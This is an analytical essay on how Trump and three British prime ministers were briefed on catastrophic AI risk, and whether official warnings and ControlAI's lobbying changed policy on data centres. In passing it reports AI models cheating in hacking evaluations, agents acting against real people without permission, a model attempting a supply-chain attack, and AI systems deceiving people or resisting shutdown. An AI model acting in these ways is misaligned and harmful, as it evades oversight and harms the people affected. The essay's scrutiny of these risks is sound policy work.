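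Meanwhile, people around Trump were offering reasons to distrust those who gave the warnings. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Trump's allies had circulated talking points to the White House about the movement's oddities and Amodei's role in it. An unnamed senior official said that some people had advised against an earlier meeting because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

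Trump invited Amodei to dinner anyway, on 27 September, for their first one-to-one meeting. Amodei's opponents circulated a hostile brief beforehand. Axios reviewed the document, and *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) quotes from it, so its contents are fairly certain. Its unknown authors imitated the style of Trump's posts, accused Amodei of "a long record of attacking Trump" and mocked his forecast about job losses. Only an unnamed source says that the brief was likely to reach Trump. The passages Curi quotes do not discuss loss of control or biological weapons. Reading them would have told Trump about Amodei's politics but would not have helped him judge whether Amodei's warnings were right.

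Trump confirmed the dinner, but the White House released no account of the conversation, according to CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Amodei had written that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He may have repeated that to Trump, but he also had a dispute with the government to raise. Two days before the dinner, an appeals court had upheld the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which lets the Pentagon remove the company's products. ABC News' *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate* (2026) traces that dispute to Amodei's refusal to drop his concerns about the use of Anthropic's models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

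### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump met the heads of most of the big American technology companies, who disagreed about the danger. *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI* (Huo) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown, while Nvidia and Meta opposed one. Trump described "a lot of commonality in the room". He was announcing an agreement, so he had reason to stress what the companies shared, but anyone relying on his description would not have learned that they were divided over the main question.

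The agreement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump signed with the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia. Brockman, who had shown him Sora two years earlier, signed for OpenAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of its text. Each company undertakes to:

- monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical threats;
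- have an internal team check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems;
- bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to check the same things;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the reports.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories do accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a testing method, so two companies could pass audits that examined different things. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. None of the four commitments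 sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training a model.

Several guests didn't sign the accord, including Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and AMD, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon own many of the data centres that run other companies' models, so some of the largest builders made no promise.

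Trump still supported expanding data centres, and at the launch of a government website that day he said, "We do not surrender to fears about what technologies will do to us." The accord does not make permits, power or chips depend on compliance, so his support for the build-out remained unconditional. He said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

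### Jay Clayton's task force

Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that would advise him on AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Independent scientists were not on that list, but they became involved later in October, when the force held its first meeting and asked the president's science council to study three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). That study could give Trump a formal scientific assessment of whether people might lose control of AI.

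Sacks leads the council that will write the study. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that the study will draw on experts including Nobel laureates, so Trump could receive a wide range of views. But he could also receive a summary by a chair who opposed most guardrails before the study began. A chair who favoured strict regulation would raise the same problem. In either case, it would help if Trump received the experts' disagreements in their own words.

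Clayton has sounded more willing to regulate than Trump. He said on 17 October that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and that the force was considering whether to make companies report incidents. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) says he cited a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's report is also meant to cover the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The force has 120 days to submit it, so it is due about 1 February 2027 if the count began with Clayton's appointment.

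The elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Two days later the Justice Department announced its own AI task force to protect American AI from foreign actors and fraudsters (Novak, *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*). Neither event noticeably changed what Trump said. On 28 November he wrote that a Fox News presenter should say "Super Intelligence, not Artificial Intelligence", and that the head of the financial markets regulator would soon make the term mandatory (Sputnik, *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US*, 2026). According to Bloomberg, a binding rule would probably need a formal procedure and might violate the constitutional right to free speech (cited in Kommersant, *Трамп потребовал сделать термин «сверхинтеллект» обязательным к использованию*).

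The new name for AI could make it harder to brief Trump on the risks. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for the future systems they fear most. Since 29 September, American officials have had to use nearly the same term for all AI, including the software behind a government website. Trump could therefore mistake a warning that nobody knows how to control superintelligence for a claim about chatbots he has already seen working safely.

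### The administration's case against slowing down

The best argument for Trump's policy starts from a belief that many worried researchers share, that AI could soon transform economic and military power. If they are right, falling behind China might itself be a disaster, and American restraint would make that more likely. Recursive self-improvement strengthens the argument, because a country a few months ahead when research sped up could gain a very large advantage. Trump applied this reasoning internationally at the United Nations on 22 September, when he promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*.

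His supporters also distrust regulation that the largest companies ask for. Sacks has warned that virtually any guardrails would risk concentrating power in a few of them. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a fiercely partisan essay, argues that the leading developers raced ahead without such rules and now want rules whose compliance costs would shut out smaller competitors. Vice-President JD Vance has asked why the biggest AI companies are begging the government to regulate them.

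Finally, the government can already respond to particular dangers. Sacks says existing liability law gives companies a reason to prevent harm. He has also said he would support any company that slowed down because its unreleased models were frightening. The export controls on Anthropic showed that Washington could force a model offline quickly without a new law. Waiting to legislate also gives officials time to learn which checks work.

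Liability is a weak deterrent against catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage and there might be nobody left to sue it. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is why Amodei wants regulation that covers every American frontier developer. The fear of a cartel is reasonable, but Congress could exempt smaller companies by applying the rules only to those that train models with very large amounts of compute.

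The argument about China is the hardest to answer, and its strength depends on the length of the delay. Amodei puts the American lead at six to 12 months, and Trump puts it at 12 to 18. A six-week delay, like the one Amodei announced for his next model, would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead and less than a tenth of an 18-month one. China is therefore a good reason to reject a long halt by the United States alone, but a much weaker reason to reject compulsory tests that take a few weeks. The argument also works only if the country that wins the race can control what it has built, which the worried researchers doubt.

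### Ignorance or disagreement

Trump may hold his position because he does not clearly understand the risk, or because he has heard the warnings but gives more weight to China, growth and the advisers who think the danger is exaggerated. The evidence about what he has been told varies considerably in quality.

| Date | What reached Trump | Basis for the account | Was catastrophe discussed? |
|---|---|---|---|
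| June 2024 | OpenAI's demonstration | Unnamed people | Not in what they described |
| Spring 2026 | Sacks's call about the draft order | Unnamed people; Trump's objection is on the record | Not reported |
| 17 June 2026 | G7 lunch | Confirmed remarks from a closed meeting | Bioterrorism and a "singularity" |
| 10 September 2026 | A reporter's question | On the record | Yes, human extinction |
| 27 September 2026 | The brief against Amodei | Axios reviewed it; an unnamed source thought it likely to reach him | Not in the passages quoted |
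| 27 September 2026 | Dinner with Amodei | Trump confirmed the dinner | Unknown |
| 29 September 2026 | Meeting with executives | Public event and signed text | The accord covers biological and chemical threats |

By September 2026 at the latest, Trump knew that some people expected AI to destroy humanity, because he publicly denied that it would. The only person in these accounts who clearly asked him about extinction was a reporter, whose question didn't explain how it could happen. He may therefore have heard the claim without hearing the argument for it.

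The Los Angeles Times' unnamed industry source leaned towards the first explanation. "It's not clear the president understands the technology," the source said, adding that he might "just be figuring out what all of this means". The source speaks for an industry that was negotiating with Congress over regulation, and may not have had much contact with Trump. The source also said that the leading companies were concentrating on lawmakers rather than on convincing him. If Trump doesn't understand the risk, that may be part of the reason, since those companies were best placed to explain it.

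Several of Trump's actions fit the second explanation better. He rejected the draft order because it might slow companies down. His government restricted Anthropic's models on security grounds and, during his visit to Beijing in the spring, showed interest in negotiating AI guardrails with China. He then signed an accord that treats biological and chemical threats as things companies should monitor, which would be odd if he believed the whole danger was a hoax. But public opinion could also explain why he signed. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) cites a poll in which 74% of Americans said they did not trust AI executives.

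Trump's words fit the second explanation less well. A leader who had weighed the danger against competition with China would normally say that the danger was real but losing was worse. Trump says there is no danger. Sacks or another sceptic might have persuaded him, which would count as informed disagreement if he could say why the worried researchers were wrong. His reported reasons are that something will always be able to stop the machines, which assumes the point in dispute, and that critics are conspiring, which is a claim about their motives.

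Both explanations are probably partly right. Trump has consistently stated a considered preference for speed, and there is no public evidence that he understands how people might lose control of AI. He meets one test of adequate information, because he had been told of the risk before he backed more data centres on 29 September, but he has not shown that he can state the expert disagreement correctly, which is another test. A better briefing might not change his policy, because his main reason for going fast is competition with China.

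His briefing papers would be the best evidence for deciding between the two explanations, especially any that gave the range of expert estimates or explained why switching a system off might fail. They may stay secret for years, because the public normally can't request presidential records until five years after a president leaves office. Sworn testimony from Bessent, Cairncross or Sacks would also help. Democrats will be able to call hearings from January, but the White House may try to stop advisers from describing private conversations.

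Trump's response to Clayton's report may provide some evidence sooner. If he describes the argument about loss of control accurately and still opposes conditions on data centres, the second explanation will look much stronger. If he changes course after hearing that argument clearly for the first time, he probably hadn't understood it before, though a Democratic Congress could also give him political reasons to change. A reporter could test his understanding without waiting for the report by asking him what would happen if the AI had copied itself elsewhere before anyone reached for the "little gear".

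## Official warnings to British prime ministers, 2023 to 2026

British governments have published several of the warnings their ministers received, whereas Trump's briefing papers may stay secret for years. Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham governed in turn as frontier AI grew more capable, and each had officials whose job was to study its dangers. Comparing the three gives some idea of what an official warning can change.

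### Sunak and the Bletchley summit

On 24 May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis at a roundtable. By the government's account, they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Sunak seems to have had little other contact with Anthropic while in office. Officials reviewed his dealings with the company when he later became a senior adviser to it. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* mentions the roundtable and some large events he may have attended. Officials saw no suggestion that he had made decisions with the job in mind.

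Sunak also had advice from his own civil servants. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* acknowledged that the abilities of the latest models "have appeared faster than we expected". In a speech on 26 October 2023, Sunak described losing control of AI as an extreme but unlikely risk. He told people not to lose sleep over it yet, and added that some experts thought it would never happen. Most other leaders have not publicly described both the danger and the disagreement about it.

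A week later he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain highlighted the risk of "serious, even catastrophic harm" from advanced AI, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. On 2 November he turned the Frontier AI Taskforce into the permanent AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* set out a remit ranging from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely".

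Sunak therefore responded to the warning mainly by funding research into the risk. He did not legislate, and he left office six months before Britain adopted its national plan for AI infrastructure, so he never had to decide whether to attach safety conditions to a build-out of that size.

### What Starmer's government inherited

Labour came to power in July 2024 after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes that pledge and criticises ministers for not having introduced a bill more than a year later. Its author supports the government's investment in AI infrastructure. Starmer also inherited the institute and its research. In January 2025 he adopted Matt Clifford's plan to build AI infrastructure quickly, which did not require safety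 tests for the approval of any data centre.

A month later, in Munich, his technology secretary, Peter Kyle, declared that Britain would "reject the doomsayers and the pessimists", but he had plainly been told of the risk. In the same speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that government scientists were studying AI's potential to help with biological weapons and how it "could undermine human control". His letter to Parliament that month cited the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that danger could come from the models themselves.

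Kyle reconciled the warning with his optimism by treating safety as a means to growth, saying in Munich that businesses would only use AI if they could trust it. That day he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gave weapons, hacking, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the institute's focus, and quoted his assurance that its work wouldn't change. His argument about trust works for faults that put customers off, but less well for loss of control, because a business could rightly trust the model it uses for its accounts while a more powerful successor was escaping from the developer's computers.

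There is less evidence about what Starmer himself heard. The best evidence is that Jade Leung was both his AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. So someone who knew the test results could speak to him directly. By December 2025, when it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI was testing how well models could do simplified AI research and copy themselves to other computers. Its testers could still get round the safeguards on every system they examined, although the time they needed had grown from minutes to several hours between two generations of models.

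That month more than 100 parliamentarians backed a campaign by ControlAI that urged Starmer to regulate superintelligent AI. According to City AM, DSIT replied that Britain already regulated AI and that its framework could keep up. But in April 2026 two of Starmer's ministers publicly warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that new models were becoming able to find weaknesses in computer systems, work that had previously required rare expertise.

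Meanwhile, ministers were choosing sites for AI Growth Zones. *Zoned by the Applicants*, by europeanpowell, summarises an October 2026 report by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, which europeanpowell had advised on the report. According to the report, all 30 outside organisations that ministers met about AI infrastructure in the three months before the government published its growth-zone policy in November 2025 were businesses. AISI is part of government, so the count excludes it. Its scientists may have commented on the zones internally, but there is no public sign that they did.

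Starmer probably knew of the risk and left AISI to deal with it while other officials arranged the building of AI infrastructure. It is unknown whether he could have explained how experts disagreed.

### Burnham's first four months

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and the first objections he heard to data centres were about water and electricity. LBC's *Do we really need this many?* reported that, with half of England in drought, campaigners said a single large data centre could use 1.5 million litres of water a day. One campaigner also complained that developers don't have to reveal what their data centres are for. That matters for catastrophic risk too, but her examples were deepfakes and chatbots that talk to children.

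Later, Ian Lavery, a Labour MP worried about land and jobs in his constituency, asked Burnham to stop approving data centres until regulation caught up. Burnham replied that he wouldn't go "as far as a moratorium" and that a data centre could be a "magnet" for other investment (James, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*). Neither man is reported to have mentioned dangerous AI systems.

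The AI Security Institute (AISI) was publishing worse news during the same period. In May 2026 it published a report on how people's ability to oversee AI could degrade. In July its staff described cheating by models in all of its hacking evaluations. By late September they had disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission during a routine test. In October they published a follow-up on why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. Much of what AISI told Burnham in November was therefore available to any minister who had followed its work.

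Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he "had to be persuaded to appoint an AI minister in the Cabinet" and was now "extremely relieved" that he had, LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported. He credited the minister, Kanishka Narayan, with raising everyone's understanding "far beyond where it was just a few months ago". Politicians rarely volunteer such remarks, which makes these more credible than most. They suggest that ministers understood AI poorly in the summer. They also show how much can depend on one appointment, and Narayan has to balance explaining AI's risks with promoting AI infrastructure.

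### AISI's letter

On Saturday 28 November the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) said that a cyberattack had prompted it to take services offline. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis that day. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he asked both what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were about the pace and what governments should do. AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote the institute's four-page letter, which is dated 29 November.

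Burnham read parts of the AI Security Institute's letter aloud on Monday to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the MPs who chair the House of Commons select committees. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) appeared at 2.58pm, before the government released the full letter at 3.24pm, so the earliest coverage probably relied on the passages he had chosen.

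In those passages, de Zoete and Burnikell began by observing that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was accelerating. The companies' own figures and METR's study of Anthropic support these claims.

They were much less sure how far it would go. They called it "highly uncertain" whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement, but thought the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". These statements are compatible, because someone who raised their estimate from 5% to 20% would think the event much closer and still be very unsure that it would happen.

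In a blunter passage on safety, which The Straits Times quoted, De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". This lack of evidence doesn't prove that the techniques will fail, but an engineer would not open a bridge without reliable evidence that it would hold. The directors' point is that developers are heading towards much more capable systems without such evidence for their safety techniques.

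This may be the most important part of the letter for a leader deciding on data centres, because it would apply even if recursive self-improvement never happened. More compute can produce more capable systems even when people do all the research. If nobody knows whether safety methods will work on those systems, building more data centres adds to the risk.

De Zoete and Burnikell concluded that AI might improve faster than people's means of overseeing and controlling it, and that the resulting harm could be significant. They were "highly uncertain" about this conclusion and applied it only to "the current course", which developers and governments can change.

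None of the passages quoted in the press gives a probability or a date, or mentions extinction or data centres. "Highly uncertain" could cover anything from one chance in a hundred to one in two, and those would justify very different policies. The phrase also describes AISI's doubt about its own conclusion, so a prime minister couldn't learn from it how widely experts disagree. AISI may have explained that in person, since Burnham's office mentions conversations with the institute in the preceding days.

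### Burnham's evidence to the Liaison Committee

Burnham read the conclusion to MPs, including its qualification, but his own summary was stronger. He told the committee that the world was "at the tipping point" where AI could start to cause significant harm. His office said in a statement that the world was approaching a tipping point, which it described as the moment when AI could improve itself in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. In the passages Burnham read out, the directors did not say that the world was at or approaching a tipping point.

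His office also had him say that frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected". That isn't true, because the company heads Ursula von der Leyen relied on in 2025 had forecast very rapid progress. Most surveyed experts expected slower progress, though, and British officials had already recorded their own surprise in 2023. The exaggeration matters because a government that believes nobody predicted this pace has no reason to ask why it didn't listen to the people who did.

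Burnham tried not to sound alarmist, saying it was not "all doom" and calling AI a potential "major force for good". He also told MPs that the speed and nature of the DWP attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise could come from organisations looking harder for AI's involvement. Even if all of it is real, it is evidence of misuse and little indication of whether AI systems will escape control. An MP who heard the two subjects together could easily have taken the attack as proof of AISI's conclusion.

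That evening the government published a further two-page letter on AI, from Burnham to the committee.

### Why the warning came when it did

AISI's letter cannot have been the only cause of Burnham's statement. He had called Amodei and Hassabis the day before the letter's date. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) shows that his office had also given the press extracts about the "huge risks" of frontier AI before he appeared. Officials would normally need more than a day to devise a named international agreement with four principles. De Zoete and Burnikell may have been writing down what AISI had already told him.

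The summer's incidents alone don't seem to have convinced Burnham. In September, about seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, he gave Ed Davey only a brief answer about national security. But the incidents may have made him more willing to believe a later warning, particularly once AISI had seen agents misbehave in its own tests.

The attack on the DWP better explains the urgency of that weekend, because it affected a department he was responsible for and became public on the day he made his calls. It also explains why he ordered reviews of cyber defences, but not why he talked about AI that builds AI, since nothing published about the attack involves that.

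Two events in the weeks before the letter were more relevant to its subject. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI, and a few days later METR published its study of the company. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some safety researchers said the findings made them feel physically ill.

Press and political attention to AI was growing too. The Bank of England had warned about frontier AI the week before, and earlier in the month the NCSC had told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. A series of technology failures had disrupted work and travel. Burnham found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a prominent issue since July.

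Most likely, AISI and a minister whom Burnham trusted persuaded him over several weeks by explaining new evidence about AI research, and the cyberattack made it easier for him to speak out that Monday. The letter gave him an official source to quote. Records of when his staff began drafting the G20 plan would test this. A start in September would suggest that the summer's incidents prompted the plan, while a start in late November would suggest that the letter or the attack did.

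### Too alarmist or too weak

The main objections to a warning of this kind were published before AISI sent it. In September, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that fears of recursive self-improvement rest largely on the idea of a runaway superintelligence. He pointed out that researchers have used older models to help build newer ones for years, and that attempts to have AI train AI had produced "minor improvements, but not big creative leaps" (Mint's *AI could become ‘a danger to people’*). The same month, OpenAI said that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening.

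*Iron Makes Iron*, a personal view by an OpenAI employee, makes the broader complaint that the debate has become extreme and oversimplified. It argues that this could lead governments to treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, or to ban progress in fields such as biomedicine. But its author also thinks it would be a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight. Burnham warned about that outcome, so the complaint applies better to some campaigners than to him.

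The essay also reports doubts about METR's study. Anthropic removed a lot of data from the public version, and its spending on compute has been growing even faster than its models' abilities. The extra compute, rather than help from AI, might explain much of the progress. If so, recursive self-improvement is further away than AISI suggested, but data centres matter more, and a government that helps build them has more influence over the pace of AI progress.

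Others would find Burnham's response too weak. The LabourList article called for Parliament to outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence and make AISI the regulator. Jonathan Berry, a former Conservative AI minister, wanted binding global rules with "tripwires" that would require powerful models to be tested and have off switches. Companies can refuse both Burnham's request that they be open and his offer of AISI's help with testing.

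AISI may have its own reasons for restraint, since scientists who need companies' cooperation might hesitate to recommend a law those companies dislike. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it in October as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder. Still, "no reliable evidence" is strong language for a government body to use about an industry that ministers are courting.

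### What followed the letter

Burnham's office listed new steps, earlier spending and responses to the cyberattack in one press release, so readers could easily credit the letter with measures it did not prompt.

| Step | Position on 1 December 2026 | Connection with the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the letter | Complete | Burnham asked AISI to publish it |
| AI Cabinet committee, chaired by Burnham | New announcement | Same day; its job also includes promoting AI's benefits |
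| "Manchester Compact" on AI safety | Goal for the G20 summit in November 2027 | Same subject, but preparation probably began earlier |
| AISI's proposals for international standards | Due before the G20 meeting in Miami | Same day |
| Reviews of the DWP attack and of all departments' cyber defences | Under way or on order | Response to the attack |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament, with a new amendment promised | Older than the letter |
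| £500m for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services | Already in the Budget | Older than the letter |

The Cabinet committee could matter most. Under Starmer, there was no public sign that the people who studied catastrophic AI risk advised those who approved AI infrastructure. A committee chaired by the prime minister could have the same ministers consider both subjects at the same meeting. It could also spend its time on growth, since its remit covers both growth and risk.

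The G20 plan is more ambitious but slower. Burnham wants members to agree that people must keep control "at every level" of AI development, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. The United States is a member, and Trump has dismissed the need for such guardrails. Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait for the summit in November 2027. If the whole industry kept up the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, it would make about as much progress in one year of waiting as in two years at the earlier rate.

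### Whether the build-out changed

There is no public sign that the warning changed AI Growth Zones, data-centre approvals or spending on public compute, or that any of them gained a safety condition. The press release of 1 December mentions no such change. Two days is very little time to change planning policy, so the lack of a change doesn't show that Burnham has decided against one.

Only a month earlier, however, on 28 October, his government had announced new terms for data centres, called the Data Centre Covenant. Owners must invest in local communities, create local jobs and protect water supplies. In return they get grid connections and can generate their own power while they wait, according to LBC's *Chancellor keen for more UK data centres*. An earlier account of the plan, in TechRadar's *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*, also mentions sustainability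 and energy use. None of the reported conditions concerns the capabilities of the AI systems that the data centres run.

The chancellor, John Healey, then said he was ready to back more data centres if they benefited communities, partly because he wanted NHS and security data kept in Britain. In *Data Centers In The UK* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects British capacity to grow from about two gigawatts to more than six by 2030. Since January 2026, ministers have been able to approve the largest projects without waiting for a local council.

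The covenant shows that the government can make a grid connection conditional on good behaviour. A safety condition would be harder to write, because the owner of a data centre often rents it to the company that trains the models. The condition would have to cover the tenant, perhaps by requiring the owner to refuse very large training runs unless the developer had let AISI test its previous model. The condition would also come late for some sites. Ten large data centres in the North East had planning permission six months before Starmer's government declared a growth zone there, so electricity may be the only thing ministers can still withhold from sites like those.

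The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill comes closest to a new safety rule for data centres. It would apply cyber security rules to them and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. This should help keep intruders out and might make a model harder to steal. But as the government describes it, the bill would not require anyone to test a model before training a larger one, or to tell ministers that a model had escaped from its developer.

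Burnham's stated reasons for backing data centres are investment and local revenue. He could also defend approving them without such conditions by arguing that developers would otherwise build abroad, but he has not publicly made that argument.

The strength of the three prime ministers' responses did not match the strength of the evidence. Sunak had the least evidence and founded an institute. Starmer's government had two more years of research, and its technology secretary mocked the doomsayers. Burnham had the strongest evidence and gave the starkest warning, but had so far left the terms for building unchanged. He is the only one of the three known to have received a written official warning, addressed to him by name, while the build-out was under way. The warning came after the covenant but before the next round of permits and grid connections, so he will have AISI's conclusion when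 he decides on those.

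## Whether briefings change politicians' minds

Andy Burnham credited his AI minister with raising the Cabinet's understanding of AI, but one prime minister's recollection isn't enough to establish how often briefings change politicians' minds. ControlAI, which warns politicians about extinction from AI, has briefed well over a hundred British lawmakers and published its results. Economists have also run experiments on how officials use evidence, though on far more familiar subjects than human extinction.

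### Inside the ControlAI briefings

Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians. Her *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) covers the first few months, and its sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, runs to February 2026. By then she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to politicians directly and 14 to staff only. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

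In her first account, García Martínez judged that 80–85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from occasionally using a chatbot for tasks such as drafting a speech. One told her that if a company's system posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. Many were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives people or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to. MPs typically have three to five staff, many busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none, so hardly anyone in these offices has time to read about AI.

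These are one campaigner's impressions, and she didn't test anyone's knowledge. But the people she met had agreed to a meeting about AI, so they probably knew more about it than colleagues who never replied.

She found it more effective to show lawmakers who had given the warning than to give it herself. She handed them the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and let them read the list of signatories, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She then explained that developers train AI systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and that even developers understand little of what goes on inside them. Lawmakers also readily followed comparisons with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which have to pass safety checks before the public uses them. For those who wondered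 whether voters cared, she brought press cuttings and a YouGov poll in which 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

Some lawmakers suspected company heads of talking up the danger to attract investors. She answered that the same warning came from independent scientists and from employees willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. Others were fatalistic and asked how governments that couldn't keep harmful videos off the internet would manage something this powerful.

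A lawmaker could leave such a meeting convinced but not adequately informed. The list of names shows that serious people are worried, but it doesn't show that a quarter of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 1% or less. García Martínez discusses doubts about the risk mainly as obstacles for the briefer to overcome. Technology companies leave out the reasons for worry, and several MPs told her that the companies' lobbyists dwell on the benefits. Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat peer, said in June 2026 that his committee's briefings on AI "seemed to come from two directions", and he named the technology sector as the first, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary debates. A politician who heard from a company and then a campaigner would still have to guess where most researchers stand.

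### What the signatures show

ControlAI asks the lawmakers it briefs to sign a short statement. Signatories cite the experts' 2023 warning, say that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised. According to lgonza and a co-author, 125 politicians had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Of the lawmakers who did not support the campaign before their meeting, 48.5% signed.

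That rate is weaker evidence of a briefing's effect than it seems. The signatures are public, but ControlAI supplied the figures for meetings, and outsiders can't check them. The politicians also chose whether to attend. ControlAI approached every lawmaker in Britain, or about 1,400 people, judging by lgonza's figure that the 125 signatories are about 8.9% of the total. The campaign held a little over 160 meetings, so at most about one lawmaker in nine came to one. Those who came may well have already been worried about AI or technology companies.

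Above all, the rate has no comparison group. It excludes politicians who had already signed, but includes those who would have signed if they had only been emailed the statement. If 40% of the people ControlAI met would have done so, the briefing raised the rate by only 8.5 points. Some politicians did sign without being briefed first. Even if the 48.5% applied to all 160 meetings, it would account for about 78 signatures, leaving more than 45 from politicians who signed without a meeting or before theirs began.

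The signing rate also rose over time. In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three lawmakers signed. If that was true of the first 70 and the average after 160 was 48.5%, roughly 60% of the later group must have signed. She advised keeping about 80% of a pitch the same, so better explanations are unlikely to account for the whole rise. She gives a better reason, that after 40 or 50 politicians had signed, they introduced colleagues, who found it easier to join people they trusted. She also mentions the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI.

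Signing the statement also demands fairly little of politicians, who don't have to vote against their party or turn away a data centre. Early on, staff and MPs warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", so the first signatories probably did feel some risk. But the statement only reports what experts have said about extinction, and a politician can sign it without thinking extinction likely. A Labour MP who signs is asking the government to keep a promise from the party's own manifesto.

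lgonza and the co-author try to make up for the missing comparison group by setting ControlAI beside eight other British campaigns, and conclude that it was among the fastest. That depends on whom one counts. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. ControlAI's Westminster supporters divide almost equally between the two Houses, so it had about 46 MPs after 16 months, well under half the monthly rate. The People's Pledge had a popular cause, a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days, while ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament and a subject few MPs had heard of. Campaigns that differ this much can't show what would have happened without the briefings.

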